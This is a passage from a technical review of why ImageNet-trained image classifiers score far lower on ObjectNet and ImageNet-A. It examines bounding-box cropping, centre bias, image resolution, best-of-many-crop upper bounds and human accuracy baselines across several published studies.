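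The mapping could lower an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy by more than 2.3 points. CLIP was trained on captions that mention French presses and espresso makers, and may represent the two similarly. A ResNet-152 learned "espresso maker" only from the photographs that ImageNet's annotators put in that class. Even if the loss were several times as large for the ResNet-152, most of its 40-point gap would remain.

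## Cropping ObjectNet photographs to the object

Inexact class names explain only part of the ObjectNet gap, so most of it must come from the photographs themselves. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, but Borji attributes much of it to the other objects in the picture. Borji tested this by cropping each photograph to the labelled object. Cropping raised accuracy, but the reported gains range from about 4 to 30 points, mainly because testers prepared the uncropped photographs differently.

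### The evidence for background, rotation and viewpoint

ObjectNet records the room, camera angle and rotation each worker was told to use, so its creators, Barbu and colleagues, could check how much each one matters. For each class, they ranked the settings from best to worst by ResNet-152 accuracy, then averaged over all classes. This gave the differences of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They add that using only the better settings brings accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper found this result crucial because it seemed to rule out some other main cause, such as lighting.

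However, ranking the settings in this way exaggerates the differences between them. Barbu and colleagues expected a network that ignored the background to do about equally well in every room, but in a small sample some rooms will score higher by chance. ObjectNet has about 41 photographs of each matching class per room. If a network's true accuracy on a class were 30% in all four rooms, its measured accuracy would still differ by about 15 points on average between the best and worst rooms. For a class with 10% accuracy, the difference would be about 10 points. Chance could matter even more for rotation, because there are only about three photographs of a class at each of the 50 rotations.

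Picking the best settings and measuring accuracy on the same photographs has this problem too. A fairer test would rank the settings on half the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half.

The differences also compare the best setting with the worst, whereas ObjectNet's overall score is an average over all settings. If that average lies halfway between best and worst, moving every photograph to the best room, rotation and viewpoint would add about 7.5, 10 and 7.5 points respectively. If the effects add up, the total is 25 points, well below the 40 to 45 points that need explaining. The effects could be larger in combination, for example when a chair is both upside down and in a bathroom.

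### The evidence for clutter

Borji's objection rests on the difference between object recognition and object detection. A recognition network assigns one label to a whole picture, while a detection network locates each object, draws a box around it and labels it. Barbu and colleagues call the networks they tested "object detectors", but all six are recognition networks, trained on ImageNet photographs that often show a single object close up. Borji considers it a major flaw to test such networks on scenes with several objects. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a toaster, a network that outputs "toaster" is marked wrong even though the toaster is there.

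Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as centred and many of the backgrounds as uncluttered, but they didn't tell workers where in the room to put the object or how tidy the surroundings should be. Another NeurIPS reviewer listed clutter and occlusion among the variations the dataset failed to control. Borji's first paper reports an impression that ObjectNet's scenes contain more objects than ImageNet's, but doesn't measure clutter.

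Later measurements support both descriptions. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, cut ObjectNet photographs into crops at nine positions and many sizes. With the best crop size at each position, a ResNet-50 was about 23 points more accurate at the centre than at the worst position, compared with a difference of only a few points on ImageNet. The labelled object is therefore usually in the middle of the photograph. They attribute this strong centre bias to the long, narrow shape of phone photographs. They also found that ObjectNet images contain more distracting objects than ImageNet images do.

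### Borji's boxes

To test the effect of clutter, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the 113 matching classes. Where a photograph showed several objects of the same class, such as chairs around a table, the box included all of them if possible. Borji then ran AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet on both the crops and the whole photographs.

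Cropping the photographs to a box around the object raised accuracy by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy on bananas rose even more, from 26.88% to 70.3%. Safety pins were the easiest class for nearly all the networks, with or without cropping. Their photographs typically show a single pin in someone's hand, so there is little clutter for cropping to remove.

The gain is only 10 to 15 points when measured from the scores Barbu and colleagues published. Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than theirs, which made the gain look larger. Barbu and colleagues had not yet released their code, so Borji couldn't run their exact procedure on the boxes. Only AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 appear in both studies.

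Borji concludes that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even with boxes. This projection subtracts 30 points, the largest gain in Borji's own tests, from the larger published gap of 45 points. It assumes that boxes would help the original code as much as they helped Borji's. Subtracting the gain of 10 to 15 points over the published scores instead leaves a gap of 25 to 35 points. With either estimate, the networks do far worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, as both Borji and Barbu and colleagues conclude.

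Cropping also improved accuracy on distorted photographs. Borji applied 14 kinds of distortion, including blur and noise, to 1,130 ObjectNet images, ten for each class. Accuracy was higher on the box crops for every kind of distortion.

### A second test of the same boxes

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, used Borji's boxes to test a family of ResNets. They trained each design on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21K, and on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images with noisy labels. For the comparison without boxes, they resized each photograph to 512 pixels on its shorter side and kept the central 480 by 480 pixels.

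The table shows top-1 accuracy with the centre crop, then with the box crop, followed by the change in percentage points in parentheses. "Three times as wide" means each layer computes three times as many features.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21K | Trained on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.8% → 35.1% (+4.3) | 35.0% → 41.6% (+6.6) | 37.6% → 42.5% (+4.9) |
| ResNet-101 | 32.2% → 37.4% (+5.2) | 39.2% → 46.1% (+6.9) | 54.6% → 49.1% (−5.5) |
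| ResNet-50, three times as wide | 33.7% → 38.4% (+4.7) | 40.3% → 46.2% (+5.9) | 49.1% → 54.7% (+5.6) |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 34.6% → 40.2% (+5.6) | 44.3% → 50.5% (+6.2) | 54.6% → 60.4% (+5.8) |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | 36.0% → 41.6% (+5.6) | 47.0% → 52.8% (+5.8) | 58.7% → 63.8% (+5.1) |

The one negative change is almost certainly a copying error. The ordinary ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M has the same centre-crop score (54.6%) and top-5 score (75.6%) as the version three times as wide, but the two networks' box scores differ by more than 11 points. If using the box raised the ordinary network's accuracy about as much as it did for the others trained on JFT-300M, its true centre-crop accuracy would be about 44%.

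In the other 14 comparisons, the box added between 4.3 and 6.9 points. The gain was about the same for weak and strong networks, at least in 2019.

The largest network trained only on ImageNet is 81.3% accurate on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gives it an ObjectNet gap of 45.3 points with the centre crop and 39.7 with the box. For the same design trained on JFT-300M, the box reduces the gap from 28.8 to 23.7 points. These gaps don't use a matched-class baseline, but comparing them is still informative. The larger training collection raised ObjectNet accuracy by 22.7 points, about four times as much as the box did.

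### Why one gain is so much larger than the other

Kolesnikov and colleagues report accuracy on the boxes close to Borji's. HyperAI's list of published scores, *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding*, gives a top-5 accuracy of 61.5% for Borji's ResNet-152. The networks that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone have top-5 accuracies between 58.7% and 64.4%. The disagreement must therefore come mostly from the scores without boxes.

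Image preparation is a likely reason. Borji's 2020 paper doesn't describe how the whole photographs were resized for the main experiment, but in the later test on damaged images, Borji resized both the whole photographs and the box crops to 224 by 224 pixels. If the main experiment used the same method, the networks received the entire scene squeezed into a small square, without the usual centre crop, which trims the edges.

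The table shows what each kind of preparation does to an example phone photograph in the tall 9:16 shape. The photograph has a square object at its centre that is a quarter of the photograph's width.

| Preparation | Share of the photograph kept | Size of the object in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph squeezed to 224 × 224 | 100% | 56 × 32 |
| Shorter side resized to 256, centre 224 × 224 kept | 43% | 64 × 64 |
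| Shorter side resized to 512, centre 480 × 480 kept | 49% | 128 × 128 |
| Box crop resized to 224 × 224 | 3.5% | 224 × 224 |

Squeezing the photograph makes the object small and flattens it to little more than half its proper height. A box crop corrects both problems, so it brings a large improvement. The centre crop that Kolesnikov and colleagues used already removes half of the surroundings and shows the object undistorted, with about nine times as many pixels as the squeezed version. That leaves less for a box crop to improve. They had also fine-tuned their networks on larger images, so the networks could use the extra detail.

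Squeezing can also work against the box crop. A ruler in a narrow box would come out almost as wide as it is long.

The gain of 4 to 7 points is the better estimate of how much cropping to the box raises accuracy in an ordinary test, because the centre crop is the standard preparation. The gain of 20 to 30 points probably includes accuracy that was lost by squeezing the photographs.

### Clutter or background?

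Cropping to the bounding box removes other objects and most of the room. If a ResNet recognises a chair better after the bathroom around it is cropped out, the bathroom may have hurt recognition even if it contained no other object from an ImageNet class. The gain from cropping therefore supports both Borji's explanation and part of Barbu and colleagues' explanation, because background is one of their three controls. Cropping doesn't change the other two, rotation and viewpoint, so they could still account for much of the remaining gap.

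In Kolesnikov and colleagues' results, excluding the copying error, the box raised top-5 accuracy by 5.1 to 8.5 points, and in every comparison this rise was at least as large as the rise in top-1 accuracy. If the box helped only by removing a rival object, such as the toaster beside the banana, top-5 accuracy should have risen less than top-1, because the network would often have had "banana" among its first five answers already. The box must therefore often have helped the networks recognise objects that had not been among their first five answers. A larger, clearer view of the object would explain this better than the removal of one or two rivals, although a very crowded scene could contain more than five rivals.

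Kolesnikov and colleagues also tested the effect of background without clutter. They cut 81 objects out of photographs and pasted each onto 41 backgrounds, such as grass, a kitchen or an underwater scene, making 3,321 images. Every object filled 80% of the image's width. Networks trained only on ImageNet sometimes named absent objects that would have suited the background. Their accuracy on these images also stopped improving as their ImageNet accuracy rose, while the larger networks trained on more data continued to improve. An unusual background can therefore mislead a network even when the object is large and the scene is uncluttered, as Barbu and colleagues argue.

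Borji's boxes could help to separate the two explanations on ObjectNet itself. Since the dataset records the room for each photograph, a tester could compare accuracy by room before and after cropping. If the rooms themselves cause errors, cropping them out should shrink the differences in accuracy between rooms. A tester could check the effect of clutter in the same way, by comparing photographs with many other objects to those with few.

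### Is the box a fair correction?

Whoever draws the box has to see the photograph and know its label, so the crop gives the network extra information. In a picture of a banana and a toaster, the box shows which of the two the label refers to. This seems fair if the aim is to test whether the network can recognise a banana, but less fair if the aim is to predict how well it would work in someone's kitchen, where nobody would draw a box.

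Borji proposed, as an alternative, testing ObjectNet with detection networks, which have to find the object by themselves. Borji's follow-up, *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022), provides ObjectNet photographs for this purpose. They cover the 29 classes that ObjectNet shares with COCO, a standard dataset for testing detection.

Cropping only the ObjectNet photographs can also make the gap look smaller than it would be if both test sets were cropped, because the published ImageNet scores come from uncropped photographs. A fair comparison would crop both, which requires bounding boxes for ImageNet too.

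In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had annotators draw boxes around the ImageNet objects that stand out at first glance in each ImageNet validation photograph. When they cropped each photograph to its largest box, the accuracy of eight models fell by 5.6 to 11.0 points. Tight crops therefore seem to harm recognition on ImageNet but help it on ObjectNet.

But the crop also changes which answers count as correct. A third of the photographs contain more than one ImageNet class, and any of these is a correct answer for the whole photograph. After cropping to the largest object, presumably only that object's label is correct. The middle column of the table is an estimate, based on details in the paper, of how well each model would do on uncropped photographs if only the largest object's label counted. It combines the model's results on the 31,448 photographs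 with one label and the 16,666 with several.

| Model | Whole photograph, any label | Whole photograph, largest object's label | Crop of the largest object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 89.0% | 78.5% | 82.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.2% | 80.6% |

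Gemma 4 is a multimodal language model, SigLIP 2 compares images with class names as CLIP does, and the other four models use only images. For all six, the stricter label rule explains the whole drop. When the same label counts as correct for cropped and uncropped photographs, cropping raises accuracy by 0 to 4 points.

Cropping both test sets would narrow the gap by between 1 and 6 points if it raises ImageNet accuracy by up to 4 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 5 or 6. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different models and the largest object in an ImageNet photograph isn't always the one that matches its original label. A direct test would crop each ImageNet photograph to the object in its original label, as Borji did for ObjectNet.

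Very tight crops can lower accuracy when the object is small. Volkov and colleagues also scored all 96,051 boxes separately, and EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58.0%. They then widened the crops as far as possible without overlapping another box, which raised the average crop from 33% of the photograph to 82%. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on these wider crops, while Gemma 4 improved less, from 59.7% to 65.8%. The wider set leaves out boxes that overlap, which may make it easier, but EVA-02's large improvement suggests that surroundings help a lot with small objects. Boxes with a wider margin might therefore raise ObjectNet accuracy more than tight ones do.

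Training also matters, since a network trained on whole scenes may do poorly on tight crops simply because it has seen few of them. Borji controlled for this in a small experiment with 1,000 COCO photographs in ten classes. He trained one ResNet-18 on whole photographs, another on box crops, and a third on objects cut out and placed on a dark background, then tested each on the kind of image it was trained on. Accuracy improved as the images showed less of the surroundings, but the test set had only 300 photographs, and Borji notes that the result needs checking on a larger scale.

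### The best crop for both test sets

Taesiri and colleagues tested a more lenient form of cropping on both ImageNet and ObjectNet. They gave each network many versions of each photograph, at different sizes and positions, and counted the photograph as correct if the network classified any version correctly. The result is an upper limit on the accuracy that a perfect choice of crop could achieve. The table shows this limit for the 36 most useful crops, along with the accuracy for the standard centre crop.

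| Model | ImageNet, centre crop | ObjectNet, centre crop | Gap | ImageNet, best of 36 | ObjectNet, best of 36 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 14.2% | 41.9 | 85.2% | 49.2% | 36.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 39.6 | 94.5% | 69.6% | 24.9 |
| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | 75.8% | 30.9% | 44.9 | 95.1% | 70.3% | 24.8 |
| CLIP, large version | 75.0% | 66.3% | 8.7 | 94.2% | 89.6% | 4.6 |

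With 324 crops, the ResNet-50 reaches 76.8% on ObjectNet, more than double its ordinary score. Part of the increase is luck, because a network with many attempts can get the right answer by chance. Random guessing with 36 attempts would score 31.9% on ObjectNet but only 3.6% on ImageNet, which has many more classes. Extra attempts therefore help more on ObjectNet, and the gap with perfectly chosen crops is probably larger than the one in the table.

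Even so, the two networks with ordinary gaps of about 40 and 45 points still have gaps of about 25 when both test sets get the best of 36 crops, so poor framing can't be the only reason ImageNet classifiers do badly on ObjectNet. CLIP has a much smaller gap with either method. On ObjectNet, it scores 30 points higher than the ResNet-50 with the centre crop and 20 points higher with the best of 36. This agrees with Kolesnikov and colleagues, who found that more training data mattered more than cropping to the box.

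### The human score of about 95%

The usual figure of about 95% for human accuracy comes from people who listed the objects in whole scenes. Borji objects that this is not the same as recognising an object without its surroundings. It also doesn't match top-1 scoring well, since that allows only one answer.

Top-5 accuracy on whole photographs is a closer match. The largest network that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on JFT-300M had a top-5 accuracy of 80.0%, 15 points below the human figure, and a top-1 accuracy of 58.7%, 36 points below. More than half of the apparent top-1 gap therefore disappears when the network may give five answers instead of one.

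No comparable human score exists for the box crops, and 95% may be too high a target for them because people also use an object's surroundings to recognise it. Volkov and colleagues found that their annotators could recognise objects from context alone when the objects were only a few dozen pixels across. They also show two photographs of white cream on skin, one at a beach, which suggests sunscreen, and one at a festival, which suggests body paint. Cropping pictures like these could lower human accuracy while raising a network's.

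Some ObjectNet photographs are hard for people with or without a box. While drawing the boxes, Borji found a spinning fan, a printer in dim light and a pet food container that one could identify only by reading its label. Barbu and colleagues had asked checkers to reject only photographs that clearly violated the instructions, so that the dataset would not favour objects that are easy for humans. They report that the photographs people consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of a class or very uninformative viewpoints.

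A preliminary figure from seven people was precise enough to show that people were ahead when a ResNet-152 scored 29%. It is much less useful now that the largest model in *Perception Encoder* scores 88.2% on the matching classes with a single answer. A new study would have to give people the same photographs, list of classes and number of answers as the models to show whether people are still ahead.

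### Boxes and newer models

Nobody appears to have published results on Borji's boxes for a model from 2025 or 2026. HyperAI lists only four results, one from Borji and three from Kolesnikov and colleagues. A network from December 2019 is still first on Papers With Code 2's similar list, *Image Classification on ObjectNet (Bounding Box)*. Such lists are often incomplete, so they are only weak evidence that no newer result exists. Volkov and colleagues ran two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, on ObjectNet in 2026, but to estimate labelling errors rather than to test the boxes.

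Cropping to the box might help newer models less. It could add at most 11.8 points for the largest *Perception Encoder* model. Taesiri and colleagues also found that zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network they tested, but not that of CLIP. They suggest that CLIP needs some background and struggles with a single object in a tight crop. *Perception Encoder* models, like CLIP, learn from images with captions, so a tight crop could lower their accuracy. Testing them with several margins around the object, on both ObjectNet and ImageNet, would show whether cropping still narrows the gap.

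## Cropping, zooming and image size on ImageNet-A

Using Borji's boxes raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 4 to 7 points compared with a standard centre crop. On ImageNet-A, tight crops raised the accuracy of six networks by 11 to 29 points.

Cropping removes the background, along with any other objects in it, and enlarges what is left, because the software resizes every image to the size the network expects. If the software shrinks a square photograph to 224 pixels wide, a beetle that takes up a quarter of the width is 56 pixels wide. After a tight crop, the same beetle is 224 pixels wide. If a network recognises the beetle only after cropping, the background may have caused the earlier error, or the beetle may have been too small.

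### Why the size of the object matters

A convolutional network has to learn from examples what an object looks like at each size. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard practice presents objects at different sizes in training and in testing. During training, the software cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. During testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the centre.

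Take an object r pixels wide in a square photograph with sides of L pixels, and let σ be the side of the training rectangle as a share of L. Then

size in training = 224r / (σL)

size in testing = 256r / L

testing ÷ training = σ × 256/224.

Since σ averages about 0.7, objects appear on average about 20% smaller in testing than in training, and in the extreme case at less than a third of their training size. Enlarging test images by a quarter should correct the average mismatch, and a ResNet-50 was most accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs at close to that size. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% at the usual 224 pixels to a peak of 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Accuracy dropped much further on small images, to 65.4% at 128 pixels and 29.4% at 64.

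Image size also affects the network's last step. A ResNet-50 averages its features over a 7 by 7 grid for a 224-pixel image, a 2 by 2 grid for a 64-pixel image and a 14 by 14 grid for a 448-pixel image. Its final layer was trained on averages over 49 squares, and averages over 4 or 196 squares have different statistics. When Touvron and colleagues retrained the last layers for 320-pixel images, accuracy rose to 79.8%.

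These gains are small, probably because most ImageNet photographs already show the object at a good size. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) compared stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet and ImageNet-A, and found that many of those in ImageNet-A were much smaller in the frame. The backgrounds were also more cluttered, and some were unusual, such as a shore with a stingray lying on it. They saw the same differences across many other classes.

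### Larger images and detectors

Li and colleagues tested whether small objects and distracting backgrounds cause the errors. They first gave four networks larger images, 800 by 600 pixels instead of 224 by 224. They then built each network into Faster R-CNN, a detection network that proposes regions likely to contain an object and labels each one. They used the label with the highest confidence score as the answer for the whole photograph.

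| Network | 224 × 224 | 800 × 600 | Detector, 800 × 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.17% | 7.28% | 10.44% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% |

The ResNet-50 gained 3.91 points with larger images, partly because the ImageNet-A filter had fixed its starting score at zero. Li and colleagues also trained the networks for ten more rounds at the larger size, so the ResNet-50 they tested was no longer the one the filter had targeted. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scores 2.17% at the ordinary size, so retraining could account for about half of the gain. The other three networks gained only 1.1 to 1.6 points.

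The extra training also enlarged ImageNet's objects, so ImageNet-A's objects were still small compared with those the networks had learned from. The experiment therefore shows that extra pixels alone did little for these networks, but it doesn't test what happens when the object takes up more of the frame.

The detectors added another 3 to 15 points, but they had several advantages besides locating the object. They were trained on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, and only on ImageNet-A's 200 classes, so they did not have to distinguish those classes from ImageNet's other 800.

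A second experiment with EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier, avoids most of this problem. The detector only proposed regions. The unchanged classifier labelled the 20 most promising ones, and its most confident label was taken as the answer. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, and from 44.70% to 53.95% for a version trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. The method was not given the object's location, so a user could obtain these accuracies in practice. However, the detector had been trained to find ImageNet-A's classes in particular, which may have steered it towards the labelled object and away from other objects nearby, such as a chair.

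### Crops drawn by hand

Li and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the labelled object in each photograph, and dropped 127 photographs that showed objects from several classes or that the volunteers couldn't recognise even with the label. This left 7,373 photographs.

| Network | Whole photograph | Hand-drawn crop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% | 25.2 |
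| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% | 24.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 29.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17% | 38.03% | 23.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 11.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% | 14.9 |

The filter can't be the main reason for these gains, because ResNeXt-101, which wasn't used in the filtering, gained more than the ResNet-50. Even with the crops, the best score in the table is about 30 points below the roughly 90% that ordinary classifiers reach on ImageNet photographs of these classes.

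To separate the effect of background from the effect of object size, Li and colleagues tried to crop each object without enlarging it. The ideal test would shrink the photograph to 224 pixels, cut out the object and give it to the network at that size. Their ResNet-50 could only take certain input sizes, so they sorted the objects into five groups and gave each group the smallest input that its objects would fit. They then repeated the test with the width and height of every input doubled.

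| Object's longer side, as a share of the picture | Photographs | Input width | Accuracy | Accuracy with doubled input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1/2 | 2,140 | 224 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 112 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 56 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 28 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| less than 1/16 | 118 | 14 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| all | 7,373 | | 16.94% | 27.03% |

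They attribute the rise from 0% to 16.94% mainly to removing the background. With every crop at 224 pixels, the score rises further to 25.17%, which they attribute mainly to size. That would make background about twice as important as size.

The split is rough because the test didn't hold size constant. An object just over the lower limit of its group almost doubled in length, and resizing to a square stretched narrow objects further. In Li and colleagues' example, an object of 107 by 73 pixels became 112 by 112. Some of the 16.94 points therefore come from enlargement. But a ResNet-50 handles tiny inputs badly even for ordinary photographs, as Touvron and colleagues found at 64 pixels, so removing the background might have helped more with a network suited to small inputs.

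The 2,140 objects in the first row already spanned more than half the picture, so they were easy to locate and covered plenty of pixels. The ResNet-50 still got 88% of them wrong after cropping, and doubling the input size raised accuracy by less than two points. For the much smaller objects in the fourth row, doubling raised it by about 20 points. Small size does make objects harder to recognise, but nearly three in ten of the photographs show large objects that the network mostly can't recognise in any of these versions.

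### A human test on the cropped photographs

Li and colleagues used the crops to build a smaller dataset of 3,286 images, ImageNet-A-Plus. They removed photographs with extremely small objects and those that a ResNet-50 recognised once cropped. They then trimmed the rest until the object took up about as much of the picture as is typical for its class in ImageNet (12% for a volleyball, 68% for a red fox). EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the trimmed images, compared with 35.48% on the untrimmed versions.

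Four people studied 600 ImageNet training photographs, three for each class, and then took a test with a 90% pass mark on ordinary photographs. The two who passed labelled 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus and scored 79.5% and 76.7%, at least 27 points above the best network.

Both scores are below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people on ImageNet-A. The second round of filtering may explain this, because it removed photographs that became easy for a ResNet-50 after cropping, and the networks generally did worse on photographs that people found harder. With only two people, individual differences could also matter.

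Humans no longer outperform every model. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* misclassifies 7.4% of ImageNet-A, or about 555 photographs. Even if all 555 were among the 3,286 photographs in ImageNet-A-Plus, the model's accuracy on the uncropped versions of those 3,286 would be 83%.

The two people had similar scores but often made errors on different images. Both were right on 384 of the 600 images, exactly one was right on 169, and neither was right on 47. Counting an image as correct when at least one of them recognised it would give a joint score of 92.2%, far above either person's own score.

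### The best of 324 zooms

Taesiri and colleagues used a similar rule to score networks on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but with different views of a photograph instead of different people. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and cut out a 224-pixel square at nine positions for each size. This gave 324 versions of each photograph, some zoomed in on a detail and others showing the whole picture surrounded by black.

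The last column of the table uses a different rule. The software takes the most confident answer from the zoomed-in versions alone, without using the label.

| Model | Centre crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 | Most confident zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 31.4% | 42.2% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 55.7% | 66.7% | 16.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 68.4% | 78.0% | 24.7% |
| CLIP, large version | 71.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 76.6% |

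The "best of" columns are upper bounds on the accuracy of any rule for choosing among the answers a model gives for different versions of a photograph. If the 324 versions produce the answers "lynx", "candle" and "dragonfly", the rule can be right only if the correct class is one of these three. To match the best-of-324 score, it would have to pick the correct answer every time it appeared. Taesiri and colleagues could do this because they had the labels, which someone classifying new photographs wouldn't have.

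Lucky guesses also raise the bound. ImageNet-A has 200 classes, so 324 random guesses would include the right one about 80% of the time, and always if they covered every class before repeating any. The ResNet-50's 66.7% is below both figures. The network gives similar answers to similar versions, so it makes far fewer than 324 separate attempts, and its lower score doesn't mean it is worse than guessing. Still, because guessing alone could produce a higher score, the bound can't show how often zooming led to real recognition. The best-of-36 column is more convincing, because 36 different random guesses would include the right class only 18% of the time.

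Zooming in mattered much more than zooming out. For 48.7% of ImageNet-A's photographs, the ResNet-50 was right only on versions resized to more than 224 pixels, while for 1.0% it was right only on smaller ones. On ImageNet-R, 3.1% needed the smaller versions, perhaps because a drawing with little texture is easier to recognise when its whole outline is visible. (One of the paper's appendix tables swaps the two datasets, but the overall scores fit only this reading.)

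Taesiri and colleagues also used the bound to build a dataset, ImageNet-Hard, from images that the large CLIP model misclassified at all 324 zooms. They took candidates from ImageNet-A and several other test sets, and kept 10,980 after checking the labels. CLIP scored 1.9% on ImageNet-Hard because the images were chosen from those it misclassified. A ResNet-50 scores near zero on ImageNet-A for the same reason. The best of the other models, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0% on ImageNet-Hard with 800-pixel images.

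### Zooming without the label

Much of the gain that remains when the label isn't used comes from the objects' position in the image. ImageNet-A has as strong a centre bias as ObjectNet, with the ResNet-50 about 25 points more accurate at the centre than at the worst position. On ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, the difference was only 1 to 5 points.

A fixed rule can exploit this bias. Enlarging every ImageNet-A photograph and keeping only the centre raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.58%, nearly as high as the 16.1% it reached using the zoom that gave its most confident prediction. A network could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by learning to rely on the centre of the picture, without becoming better at recognising unusual objects.

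The confidence rule also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.8% to 73.2%, which accounts for 2.5 of the 18.4 points by which the gap narrowed. CLIP's accuracy fell by 5.0 points on ordinary photographs and rose by 5.3 on ImageNet-A, so nearly half of the narrowing came from the fall. CLIP did better with the most confident of the ten crops that the ImageNet-A filter used, which raised its accuracy to 78.3% on ImageNet-A and slightly improved it on ordinary photographs.

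*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) describes a method for choosing whether to crop each photograph. A detector proposes boxes and gives each one an objectness score, which measures how much it looks like a complete object of any kind. The method multiplies this score by the classifier's confidence and selects the box with the highest product. It uses the answer from that box only if the product exceeds the confidence on the whole photograph multiplied by the highest objectness score. Using only the crops helped a ConvNeXt classifier and SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but hurt them on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Choosing between the crop and the whole photograph recovered the lost accuracy and kept the gains on the other three datasets.

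#### Why confidence is a poor guide

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) examined how well confidence identifies useful crops for CLIP. Popular methods make 64 random crops of a photograph, keep the ones the model is most confident about, and average the predictions. Some also adjust the model slightly for each photograph. On ImageNet-A, selecting confident crops added 18.9 points and averaging added 2.1, while adjusting the model made no measurable difference.

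Choosing confident crops helps little on the photographs that the method still gets wrong. In 49% to 73% of these errors, at least one crop led to the correct answer. Sukumar and Thayasiyam identified such errors using half of each photograph's crops and tested selection rules on the other half, so that how they picked the photographs couldn't distort the result. Confident crops gave 20.15% accuracy, random crops gave 17.17%, and crops chosen using the correct label gave 84.03%. Confidence therefore captured less than a twentieth of the possible improvement over random crops. A crop that shows only background can produce a very confident wrong answer.

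Giving some preference to larger crops, the opposite of zooming in, improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP does worse when a tight crop removes too much of the surroundings.

More computation helps some methods slightly. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), the TPT method adjusts the text side of CLIP separately for each photograph. Its ImageNet-A accuracy was 52.0% after one adjustment and 56.1% after 15, while the running time grew from 26 minutes to five hours. Another method, TPS, gained less than a point from extra adjustments. Both remain far below the near-perfect scores that CLIP reaches when someone uses the labels to choose the zoom.

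### Image size in recent models

Some recent models accept images of almost any size, so a tester can give them more detail without cropping. Schneider, Kerschbaum and Chen (2025), in *ABC*, tested this with a model built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal language model. By raising only the test image size, they increased its ImageNet-A accuracy from 12% to 47.5%. ObjectNet accuracy rose by a reported 23.4%, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy improved much less. They note that ObjectNet's photographs have 13 times as many pixels as ImageNet's on average, so shrinking them discards more detail.

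The background stayed in the picture throughout, so removing it can't explain this 35-point gain. Schneider and colleagues conclude that success on ImageNet-A depends largely on resolution. That is too strong as a general claim, because larger images added less than two points for three of the four older networks that Li and colleagues tested. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point, since almost any object can become unrecognisable in a very small image. The rise from 12% therefore partly reflects how much the smallest image size reduced accuracy.

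*Perception Encoder* shows a smaller effect in the same direction. During development, a version trained with gradually increasing image sizes scored 69.9% on ImageNet-A, and a later version with 336-pixel images scored 79.2%. Between the two versions, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on ObjectNet and by only 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The developers also made two other changes between these versions, so image size may not account for all of the gains.

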